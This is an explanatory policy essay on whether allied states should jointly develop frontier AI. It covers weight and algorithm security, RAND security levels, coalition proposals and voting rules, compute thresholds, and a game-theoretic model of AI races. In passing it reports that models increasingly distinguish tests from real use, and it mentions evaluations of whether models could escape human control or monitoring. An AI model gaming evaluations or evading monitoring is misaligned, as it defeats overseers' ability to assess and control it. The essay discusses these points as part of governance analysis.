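# Shared frontier AI development among allies: its effect on safety, security and restraint

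## What does it mean for allies to share frontier AI development?

Shared frontier AI development means that two or more allied states take part in making, testing or governing the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models can write, program, read images and operate a computer, whereas older systems each did one job. Researchers and officials have proposed several such projects, some under American leadership and some without the United States. Their reasons include cost, national independence and safety, since several governments with a say over the same technology might treat it more carefully than one would alone. But each partner is also another place from which the technology can leak.

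### How a frontier model is made

Developers begin with specialized chips, which fill whole data centers, and with data, which consists of text, images, sound and computer code. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) points out that most of the data used in frontier models is already public.

Training turns these ingredients into a model, which is a network of small processing units. Each connection between two units has a numerical strength, called a weight. Software runs examples through the network, measures how far the output is from the target, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the weights encode what the model can do. In a cheaper phase called post-training, developers then use methods such as feedback from human raters to make the model more capable and useful. According to the *International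 AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from using more computing power when the model runs, and less from making models larger.

Developing a leading system from scratch still costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the same assessment. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) projected that by 2030 the largest training run could need five gigawatts of electricity, about what a city of a million people uses, and hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment. Few companies, and few states acting alone, could afford that.

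Before release, developers and sometimes outside bodies test the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The results do not reliably predict how a model will behave in real use, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use.

A company can release a model by keeping the weights on its own servers and letting customers send requests over the internet, or by publishing the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, and users can strip out its safeguards more easily.

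### Four kinds of secret

A developer that keeps its model closed has to protect the weights, the methods used to produce them, its security plans and its test results.

Weights are the most obvious target for theft. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organization RAND, describes them as the "crown jewels" of an AI organization. A thief who has them can run the model without paying to train it. Training GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, reportedly cost $78 million, while running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. However, the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, so defenders can watch for transfers of that size.

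Algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods for training better models, are not as bulky. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), also from RAND, reports that some run to tens of thousands of lines of code, while others fit into a few sentences. Experts at the RAND workshop said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, on which nearly all current language models depend, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a stolen method can substitute for a great deal of hardware.

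Someone who steals a model's weights has one working model at once, while someone who steals the training method can improve every model they build afterwards, provided they have the chips, data and engineers to use it. An ally with few chips may therefore gain little from a training secret but still do harm by letting it reach a country with many.

Security plans and test results pose another problem, because partners need to see them but disclosure can help attackers. RAND conceded that companies cannot responsibly tell outsiders everything about their threats and defenses. Yet a government that sees none of this has to trust that a joint secret is safe. If a test finds that a model can break into a certain kind of software, an ally can use that finding to decide what to repair, but an attacker can use it to decide which model is worth stealing.

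### Five degrees of sharing

"Sharing AI with allies" can mean anything from a telephone call to common ownership. It helps to separate five degrees:

1. **Exchanging warnings and test results.** In July 2026 the British and American government testing bodies published a joint assessment of the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.
2. **Using a finished model.** A Canadian ministry pays to send requests to a model that runs on an American company's servers, and never holds the weights.
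3. **Testing a model before release.** Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, examines an American company's new model before customers get it.
4. **Joint research.** Engineers from a French and a Japanese laboratory work out a training method together, and both teams take it home.
5. **Joint training with shared ownership of the weights.** Several states pay for one data center, train one model there and decide together what happens to it.

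The last arrangement has not yet produced a frontier model. Its advocates point to precedents in other fields. Abecassis and colleagues cite the European particle physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus.

Partners also don't have to move through the five in order. A government might test a model that its citizens are not yet allowed to use, or buy access for years without learning anything about how the model works.

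Evidence about one degree of sharing may not apply to another, because the stakes and the partner's powers change. For example, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows that two allied governments can agree on a test and publish a common result. (CAISI, the US counterpart of AISI, is part of NIST, the US standards agency.) But the model belonged to a third country, so neither government had to reveal its own secrets to the other. The assessment is therefore poor evidence on whether the two could guard jointly owned weights.

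Allies' powers vary just as much, depending on their role. A customer can complain about a model or stop paying for it, but cannot halt the training of the next one. A testing body can find a fault, but whether the developer acts on it depends on the law or the developer's goodwill. A co-owner may hold a veto. So allies who failed to influence American companies as customers might still succeed as owners, and years of smooth cooperation on testing would not prove that co-owners could agree to stop development.

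### What counts as discipline

"More careful" needs a definition specific enough that evidence could show a coalition does not meet it. Safety discipline here means the habits of following safety norms, keeping secrets and exercising restraint.

Safety norms are agreed tests, limits and stopping rules that apply before a developer trains a model further, uses it or releases it. Today they mainly take the form of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks, in which companies describe how they will manage risk as their models improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, mostly voluntarily. More discipline would mean that developers set limits in advance, have independent testers run the tests, and change their plans when the results are bad. Less discipline would mean that they cut tests short to meet a launch date, or loosen limits when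 a model reaches them. The number of tests is a weak measure of discipline because tests predict a model's behavior imperfectly.

Information security means protecting weights, methods and plans from theft, leaks and insiders. A project is more secure if it can resist stronger attackers. Storing extra copies at less protected sites makes it less secure, as does letting too many people know a whole method.

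Restraint is choosing to delay, limit or forgo a capability that is within reach. A coalition that falls a year behind because its members are quarreling over the budget has not shown restraint, although the result may look the same from outside. Evidence of restraint therefore has to include some sign that the project could have gone ahead and that someone decided against it.

These habits can conflict. Outside testers strengthen safety norms, but they also increase the number of people with access. Strict secrecy can keep a dangerous method from a rival, but also from the colleague who would have noticed the danger. A coalition may therefore do well on one habit and badly on another, and a single grade for "safety" would hide the difference.

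### RAND's security levels

Information security has the best measure of the three. RAND's 2024 study defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each by the kind of attacker that a system should be able to keep from obtaining the model weights.

| Level | Attacker | Typical means of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
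| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has less money but real access |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, plus state powers such as wiretaps |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their few top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

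The levels build on one another. At SL2 the weights stay on servers, not laptops. At SL3 even authorized staff can reach them only through software that makes copying hard. SL4 adds isolated storage and hardware that limits how fast data can leave. RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop its attacker, but makes a weaker claim for SL5, which "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations. In *Security*, a talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, one speaker gives an undated personal estimate that most frontier companies are around SL2 or SL3.

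Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built a parallel scale for algorithmic secrets. Its central measure is compartmentalization, dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it. The highest level entails work on isolated networks, security clearances, travel restrictions and possibly living quarters on site. Such rules are hard to reconcile with joint research, which is meant to let people from different countries combine what they know.

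Both scales describe attackers, and an ally does not quite fit that description. A partner's scientist who passed on a method without authorization would count as an insider, which is an SL3 threat. If the partner's intelligence service decided to take more than its government had agreed to, the project would face an SL4 or SL5 attacker whose country already had staff inside the project.

### Who is at the frontier in December 2026

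American companies lead frontier AI development. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, with Chinese models trailing by seven months on average and never by less than four. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a more recent but narrower measure, based on a benchmark index of publicly available models. On December 3, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, had the top score, 368. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

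A lead of three months limits the value of secrecy, because guarding today's weights may protect an advantage only until a model of similar strength is free to download. But the gap can be wider in the abilities that worry governments most than it is on a general index. In the joint British and American assessment, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall in hacking ability, against an average of 76.2 percent for leading US models, as Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out later, so the July figures do not describe China's current best model. Raschka notes that American companies may also have stronger models that they have not released.

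### Four arrangements to compare

How careful a coalition is can only be judged against the alternatives. The nearest is the current arrangement of competing companies. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three American "frontier champions" against a changing group of dozens in China. The other alternative within one country is a national project, in which a government brings the leading work under a single program. Both are single-nation projects because each is governed by one state's law, but a national project would race only foreign developers, whereas the companies also race each other at home.

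The third arrangement is a coalition led by the United States. Belfield proposes a partnership between the American government, its allies and companies that would move frontier training into a few heavily protected facilities and offer access to advanced chips as an incentive to join. Belfield expects it to be safer, more secure and less prone to misuse than projects led by large technology companies or by single states. No such coalition exists, so this is a forecast, and it assumes that progress will keep depending on enormous quantities of chips. Belfield says the case would be much weaker otherwise. There is some reason for caution about this assumption. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, public documents suggest that two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek rivaled leading American ones on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the computing power.

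The fourth is a coalition without the United States. Abecassis and colleagues argue that middle-sized economies must otherwise either depend on American or Chinese systems or fall behind those who use them. By their figures, the United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent. They think pooled hardware could probably produce frontier models within a few years, though keeping up would take much more money. They add that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure overstates the talent available to the coalition, because it includes people who left long ago and would have to be persuaded to return.

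Either coalition could stop at any of the five degrees. A US-led group that only exchanged test results would leave the companies competing much as before, while one that trained a model together would replace at least part of that competition.

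## What joint projects have been proposed?

Since 2024, several researchers and the head of an AI company have described allied projects in enough detail to compare who would join, who would pay and who would decide.

One proposal is Belfield's US-led partnership. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), published by the research group Forethought, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill describe how Intelsat, an international organization founded in 1964, built the global communications satellite network. They think artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most capable people at nearly all economically relevant mental work, could be developed in a similar way. MacAskill turned the idea into a draft treaty in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a Forethought note that he calls more like work in progress than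 the group's usual publications.

Abecassis and colleagues propose a partnership that excludes both superpowers. It is for "bridge powers", countries with real AI talent and hardware but too little of either to stay at the frontier alone. In June 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a looser coalition in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Its member democracies would share chips and coordinate their rules but not train models together, so Anthropic would keep its own models.

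| Proposal | Members | Who pays | Who decides | Where the weights sit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allied partnership (Belfield) | United States, Britain, EU and NATO allies, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada, Australia, and leading companies | Governments, companies and large investors | US government, after consulting partners | US data centers, possibly with copies at licensed bodies in member states |
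| "Intelsat for AGI" (MacAskill) | Founders: United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Germany; others can buy in | Shareholders, in proportion to their shares | States, with votes weighted by shares; 52% for the United States | Each founder holds an encrypted part |
| Bridge-power partnership (Abecassis and colleagues) | Middle-sized AI powers | Members, in money, hardware, data or staff | Appointed managers under member states' oversight; no voting rule yet | Founders would choose |
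| Coalition of democracies (Amodei) | Democracies first, then any state that meets the standards | Each state for itself | Each state for itself | With the companies that train the models |

### Who would decide

Belfield considers making decisions by consensus, by one vote per state, or by votes weighted by funding. Any of these could end in deadlock or leave the US outvoted, so Belfield expects the US government to make the decisions and to notify or consult its partners. An ally could bargain before joining, object afterwards and, as a last resort, leave.

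The threat to leave gives allies some bargaining power because the United States depends on them for hardware. Forethought points out that nobody can currently replace the Dutch company ASML or Taiwan's TSMC in the chip supply chain. But an ally's bargaining power is probably greatest before it signs, because if it leaves later, it cannot take with it a data center it helped pay for on American soil.

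MacAskill's treaty gives allies votes, and the satellite organization Intelsat is evidence that Washington might accept this. In 1962 Congress set up a private company, COMSAT, to build a satellite system with other countries. Two years later the United States, European states, Canada, Japan and Australia signed the interim agreements that created Intelsat. Each member's share of the votes depended on its expected use of the network, which the negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. The United States got 60.1 percent, but for fourteen kinds of important decision it also needed the support of partners with another 12.5 percent. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 percent between them, so some Europeans had to agree. On matters such as budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days without agreement, so the Europeans could not block a decision forever. In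 practice the members took most decisions unanimously.

The allies also got a promise that the terms would change, and the definitive agreements of 1973 capped the American vote at 40 percent and transferred management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself. By then the network had covered every continent for four years.

The United States had the technology and money to build Intelsat's satellite network alone, but it chose partners because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union in developing countries, and because the likely alternative was an AT&T monopoly. Intelsat is therefore good evidence that a dominant country will sometimes give other countries votes in exchange for legitimacy, and can do so within two years. It is poor evidence about safety, because Intelsat never had to decide whether to stop a dangerous experiment. The US military also kept its classified satellites separate,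 and US export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from military systems. Allies shared the commercial network, but much of what corresponds to the most sensitive parts of AI was not shared.

Under the voting rule in Forethought's draft treaty, the United States gets 52 percent of the shares and the eight other founders together get 15 percent. Another 10 percent is for all countries "in good standing", which means, among other things, that they have not trained large models without permission. Later members can buy the remaining 23 percent. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders, or six out of nine. These decisions include choosing the developer, limiting what values the AI can have, and deciding when to deploy a model or release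 its weights.

With the support of all the other founders, the United States would have 67 percent, just over the two-thirds threshold. But any shares that companies buy from the 23 percent carry no votes. If companies bought all of them and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 percent, and would exceed the threshold alone. The only remaining check would be the requirement that six founders consent. MacAskill includes this requirement in the main proposal, but the draft treaty's rule for major decisions includes only the vote share. Anyone who took up the treaty would have to add the requirement, because the allies' influence depends on it.

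The rules make restraint easier at release, when a minority can hold a model back, than during training. The treaty's list of major decisions does not include starting or pausing a training run, although two-thirds of the votes would have to approve a general safety policy in advance. MacAskill also wants kill switches in the project's data centers, with access for the leaders of every founding state. If one founder could use a switch alone, New Zealand could stop a training run in Texas, but if the founders had to agree first, the switches would add much less restraint.

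Abecassis and colleagues want managers to have enough autonomy to make quick decisions, because lengthy consensus procedures have hampered some multinational projects. This is sensible for catching up with the frontier, but it conflicts with a safety veto, which is a slow consensus procedure. In a note to their blueprint, they also expect that members with different strategic interests would find it hard to keep up a blanket refusal to share the technology. They count this as an advantage because it spreads the benefits, but it would be a disadvantage for a model that should not be shared.

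In the coalition Amodei proposes, each state would keep full authority over its own affairs. Members would make no joint decisions that an ally could veto, and an ally's influence on an American model would depend on American law.

### Where the weights would sit

Belfield would put the training clusters in the United States and have the American national security community protect them. Partner countries could use the finished model over the internet. Alternatively, licensed companies or agencies in each country could hold a copy of the weights and adapt it to local needs. Belfield compares this to a central enrichment plant that ships uranium fuel to power stations, with inspectors watching for diversion. The comparison is imperfect because weights, unlike fuel, aren't used up, and a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. Each licensed copy would add a site to defend, and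 inspectors would also have to make sure that nobody was training dangerous abilities into it.

MacAskill proposes splitting the weights so that, if the technology allows it, each founder holds an encrypted part and nobody can decrypt the whole without the consent of two-thirds of the founders. The main purpose is to prevent the United States from taking over the project once it has succeeded. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States for the same reason. Splitting protects a model better in storage than in use, because the weights are exposed wherever the model runs unless the hardware keeps them hidden. It also doesn't protect algorithmic secrets, because the project would hire one or more companies to do the development, and their engineers would know the methods.

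The bridge powers could license their models, host them centrally or publish them. A published model can't be kept secret, so nobody can say whether this project would be more or less secure than a company until the bridge powers choose.

Amodei would leave model weights with their developers and legally require strong protection for them. Sharing chips and chipmaking machines gives a partner capacity without revealing how any particular model works, so it puts secrets at less risk than other kinds of sharing. However, the coalition would also cooperate on defense, including classified computing and AI-driven research, which would increase that risk.

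### Why the proposals might lead to more care

Belfield and MacAskill both rely on a lead over outsiders, which could reduce the pressure to hurry. MacAskill would also have members ban frontier training outside the project and end all AI-related trade with countries that refused to stop their own. The resulting monopoly should let the project slow down, even if only for a few months at a time. But to get far enough ahead, the project would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise take place. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner and thinks the extra control would be worth it. This is risky because the acceleration would come first, and the restraint would depend on governments that had just spent enormous sums to get ahead.

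Belfield focuses more on how partners make decisions. Before a large training run, a joint project would have to tell its members when the run would start, how long it would last, and how much computing power and which data it would use. Someone would have to produce evidence, which someone from another country could question. Planning a surprise attack in secret would also be difficult if allies and companies had to take part, so rivals might feel less threatened.

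Forethought also argues that members of a coalition fear domination by one another, so they are likely to insist on checks that a single government might not impose on itself. This seems the best reason to prefer a project run by several governments to one run by a single government, although it concerns the abuse of AI more than accidents.

Abecassis and colleagues expect a project without shareholders to face less pressure for short-term profit, and they hope it would attract researchers who dislike the secrecy of the big companies. They do not count on the project being ahead. Amodei expects more from common tests. Independent examiners would check whether large models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, escape human control, or automate AI research, and a government could block a model that failed. Regulators in different countries could then learn from each other. But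 a country could adopt the same rules without waiting for a coalition.

Forethought lists serious drawbacks to a joint project. It could be more bureaucratic than a national one, and so fall behind or manage the technology incompetently, and more participants could make secrets harder to keep. It could also concentrate power and slow innovation compared with regulated private companies. MacAskill favors the joint project only tentatively.

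### Belfield's ranking

Belfield compares a private project, a national project and an allied one on seven properties. Each row puts the three in order.

| Property | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Allied | National | Private |
| Security | National | Allied | Private |
| Legitimacy | Allied | National | Private |
| Avoiding a harmful race | Allied | Private | National |
| Peacefulness | Allied | Private | National |
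| Resistance to misuse | Allied | Private | National |
| Feasibility | Private | National | Allied |

These are one researcher's judgments, not measurements. Belfield says that the field has no consensus on the question and that the paper is meant to contribute to the debate, not settle it. Because the ranking gives only an order, it doesn't show whether the allied project is slightly or far safer than the national one, so counting first places would be meaningless.

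An allied project would be more secure than a company but less secure than a project run by one government. Governments can impose strict vetting and guard their own sites, but including more countries adds risk. Belfield thinks strict rules could reduce that risk, as they do when the United States shares military secrets with close allies.

Belfield ranks the allied project first on safety, which here means not deploying advanced AI until rigorous testing has shown that it will not cause a catastrophic accident. He ranks it first because it would have a clearer lead, bring training together in one place and include several decision-makers. Private companies come last because they compete for customers, answer to shareholders, and do not bear all of the harm they might cause. A national government bears more of that harm but may rush for national advantage.

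A national project could centralise training just as well as an allied one. Belfield's more detailed plan also has one decision-maker that consults a number of governments, rather than several decision-makers. The safety advantage of an allied project would then depend on the allies' ability to ask awkward questions and, if necessary, withdraw their support. That advantage might be real, but it is smaller than the phrase "several decision-makers" suggests.

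The comparison with companies also depends on how the companies are regulated. Elsewhere in the same paper, Belfield recommends that developers submit risk assessments before large training runs, and that regulators have the power to stop a release. The ranking leaves out companies under such rules, which would have less freedom to cut corners. They could plausibly be safer than a badly run allied project, and they would not need a treaty between a dozen governments.

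The allied project ranks last for feasibility, which matters in a different way from its other rankings because a project that nobody builds does nothing for safety or peace. Private projects already exist, whereas Belfield expects institutions of this sort to take years or decades to set up. The plan therefore starts with a pilot, in which the partners order the next generation of chips in advance and train one model. If that went well, they would expand step by step, and could later draw in private developers by giving the project priority for the best chips. The partners could stop at each stage, but most frontier training would remain private until the later stages.

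### Open investment, and the case against a democratic bloc

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes the main alternative to a joint government project in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). Private companies would keep developing AGI under their home government's rules, with stronger corporate governance and shareholders from around the world. Foreigners would then have a stake in success without a new international organization. Bostrom admits that the model is very imperfect but considers it more practical than the alternatives, especially if AGI arrives soon.

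Open investment is certainly more feasible. It may also protect secrets better, since a pension fund in Seoul can own shares without seeing any code. But it spreads profits much more widely than control. An ordinary shareholder does not receive confidential test results, cannot halt a training run, and may well gain from an early release. Whether open investment makes development more careful therefore depends almost entirely on the home government's regulation. MacAskill's treaty includes part of the idea, the sale of non-voting shares to companies and individuals.

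Other critics object to the coalition's membership. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), the physicist Max Tegmark attacked an earlier version of Amodei's proposal, arguing that nobody can win a race to AGI as long as nobody knows how to control the result. This objection applies to any coalition whose main purpose is to reach AGI first, but it is weaker against one that would use its lead to stop.

The proposals differ in how they treat the countries they leave out. Forethought concedes that its list of founders is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, and that a project without China could lead to racing or conflict. MacAskill leaves Taiwan off the list of founders to make it easier for China to join later, which is strange because the plan depends on the chip supply chain. Belfield considers Chinese participation an unacceptable espionage risk and would offer China inspections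 and information instead. Amodei hopes that the coalition will eventually include the whole world but wants to deny chips to its adversaries in the meantime, which they would probably see as a threat.

### Do allies need to share the cost?

The economic case for joint development is that it avoids duplicated training costs. Training a model costs the same however many people use it, so ten countries that each train a similar model pay for the same thing ten times. The cost of running the model grows with the number of users, but each country can pay for its own use. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of a leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that the cost of the leading chip cluster will rise from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. They extrapolate from past growth rates and repeat a warning that this method is unreliable. Belfield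 expects a steeper rise, with a single run costing between $10 billion and $100 billion around 2030. At that price, the argument goes, even rich countries would want partners, and a few large projects would be easier to supervise than many.

Recent evidence from Anthropic's own training weakens the case that progress depends on ever larger training runs. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, says that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train. Belfield had expected models of about 2025 to need between 10<sup>26</sup> and 10<sup>27</sup>.

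The figures in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) help explain how this is possible. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before post-training begins. Yet their scores on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 133 to 140, so most of that improvement must have come after pretraining.

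Kaplan's statement covers only most of the year's models, so the largest may have used more compute. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, a Chinese technology news report from IT之家 (2026), Anthropic also believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so other developers might need larger training runs for the same result.

Even so, a cheap training run does not make for a cheap project. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. In the whole of 2023 it was $433 million. The total covers much more than the final training runs, and some of the rest pays for the research that makes those runs efficient. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes the relationship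 with a simple model:

software progress ∝ (research labor)<sup>0.55</sup> × (research computing power)<sup>0.45</sup>

Researchers, human or AI, think of ideas and write the code to try them, and computing power runs the tests. Under a formula that combines the two, doubling computing power while labor stays the same speeds up progress by about 37 percent, and doubling both doubles the rate of progress. The exponents are assumptions, but the general point that progress depends on both is persuasive, since an idea is of little use without the computing power to test it.

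Allies would therefore still have a reason to share costs, but they would fund a continuous program of experiments instead of one gigantic training run every year or two. This makes supervision harder, because governments can hold a vote before one huge run but not before each of thousands of small ones. A partner that wanted to follow the work would need its own people in the laboratory, where they would learn the algorithmic secrets.

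A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would be much easier for the bridge powers to afford than the runs Belfield foresaw. But Anthropic's runs are small because of methods it doesn't publish, and the bridge powers would not get those methods by spending money on data centers. They would also still need American chips.

A more immediate problem with the draft treaty is that its limit on training is too high to cover most of this year's Claude models. The treaty forbids members to train models with more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations without the project's approval. Most of those models used less than a tenth of that, so a company could have trained them outside the project without breaking the rule. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called Kaplan's figures bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Another user replied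 that the most capable models had probably needed more, and guessed 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations for Claude Fable 5, which would still be below the treaty's limit.

MacAskill's treaty allows the project to change the limit as algorithms improve. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended that regulation of large developers start at 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a hundredth of the treaty's limit, according to IT之家. A limit that low would cover more models and require more inspectors. Anthropic also wants independent evaluators to judge what a finished model can do, whether it can escape monitoring, and how much AI contributed to building it. These assessments measure danger better than computing power does, but they come late. Belfield defends limits on computing power because developers know how much they will use before training starts, whereas they often discover a model's abilities only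 afterward, when the model can already be stolen. A coalition that wants to stop a dangerous model before it exists still needs an early warning, but computing power is now a less reliable one than these plans assumed.

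## Would a coalition feel less pressure to race?

A developer with a rival just behind has a reason to skip fixing a problem, but a long lead would let it stop for the fix and still be first. Belfield and MacAskill both rely partly on this argument. It works only if allies make the lead longer and whoever holds the lead is willing to let it shrink while fixing problems.

### Where a longer lead would come from

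Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, argues for a lead over Chinese developers. If they are level with American developers or close behind, companies on both sides will feel pressure to release models without prudent safety measures, and governments may avoid regulation for fear of falling behind. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies may be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, compared with the present average of about seven months. Amodei, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), says the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months.

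To lengthen the lead, Anthropic wants tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking machines. It also wants action against distillation attacks, in which a developer uses fraudulent accounts to collect another company's model outputs in bulk, then trains its own model on them.

Very little of this involves pooling resources. Adding the European Union's computing power to that of the United States would increase the American total by only a fifteenth, according to figures from Abecassis and colleagues. The allies' main contribution is their hold on the chip supply chain. According to an analysis that Anthropic cites, the Chinese company Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power in 2026 as the American chip designer Nvidia. Allied governments can help maintain that gap by coordinating their export controls, without training models together. The lead-time argument therefore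 supports shared export controls more than a shared laboratory. The figure of 12 to 24 months is also only the judgment of Anthropic, which competes with the developers it wants to hold back.

Pooling computing power might matter more among American companies than among allies. In the Forethought article *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI computing power as China. But this power is split among several companies, so a leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Parrack thinks this might make the American laboratory's research 1.9 times as fast. On these figures, the United States could divert a good deal of computing power to safety and still keep pace with China, and a single American project could divert even more.

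Parrack adds that a thief who copies the weights or the training methods could quickly erase much of the lead. A coalition that gained six months by cooperating and then leaked its best method might end up with a smaller lead than it had before cooperating.

### A model of a race to build AI

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to study when competition makes developers careless. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's *s* is the probability that this AI works; otherwise it causes a disaster.

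Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. When μ is large, capability decides the race and a team gains little by skipping precautions. When μ is close to 0, the teams are nearly equal, so a team can win by taking slightly fewer precautions, and in equilibrium no team takes any.

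If teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses

*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1,

where *n* is the number of teams. A team that trims its safety slightly is more likely to win, which is worth more to it the more hostile it is. But it also accepts extra risk in the one case out of *n* in which it would have won anyway. With more teams, that second consideration counts for less, so everyone cuts further.

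If all capabilities are public, the strongest team wins, and its safety equals its capability lead over the second team divided by *e*. The table below applies the formulas to four cases, with μ set to 1. The percentages are probabilities of disaster within the model, not forecasts.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
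| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Fewer teams are safer in all of these cases, which supports merging them. Armstrong and colleagues found one exception, in which adding teams reduces the danger. This happens when skill matters enough and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

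Lower hostility also helps. When every team's capability is public, halving the hostility among five teams reduces the danger about as much as cutting five fully hostile teams to two. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims, as well as merging teams.

One surprising result is that teams are safest when they know least about who is ahead. A leader that sees a rival close behind will cut its precautions to stay in front, whereas a team that doesn't know its position can't tell when cutting them would help it win. But Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, notes that an actor who overestimates a rival may take more risk than one who knows the truth, and that an actor who learns it is far behind may give up. So it is hard to say whether a coalition should publish what it learns about a competitor.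 The British and American finding that Kimi K3 was far behind in hacking ability might reassure American companies that they have time, but a finding that it was level with them might convince them that they don't.

### Why it matters who joins

The table treats all teams alike, but a real coalition has particular members. A simplified example with invented capabilities shows why this matters. It assumes that all capabilities are public and hostility is at its maximum.

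Suppose three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3. If the second team sets its safety to zero, it scores 0.7. The leader has to score more than that, so it can set its safety no higher than just below 0.2, and the probability of disaster is just over 80 percent. If the first two teams merge and the joint team has a capability of 0.9, its nearest rival can score no more than 0.3. The joint team can then set its safety just below 0.6, and the probability of disaster falls to just over 40 percent. If the leader instead merges only with a fourth team that has a capability of 0.1, the probability of disaster stays the same, because the leader still has to outscore the team at 0.7.

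The last two rows of the next table extend the example to allies that supply chips and to a coalition that excludes the leader.

| What happens | Leader's capability | Nearest rival's capability | Leader's safety, just below |
|---|---|---|---|
| No merger | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Leader merges with the team at 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Leader merges with a team at 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| The team at 0.1 withholds equipment, and the second team falls to 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
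| Weaker teams combine and reach 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

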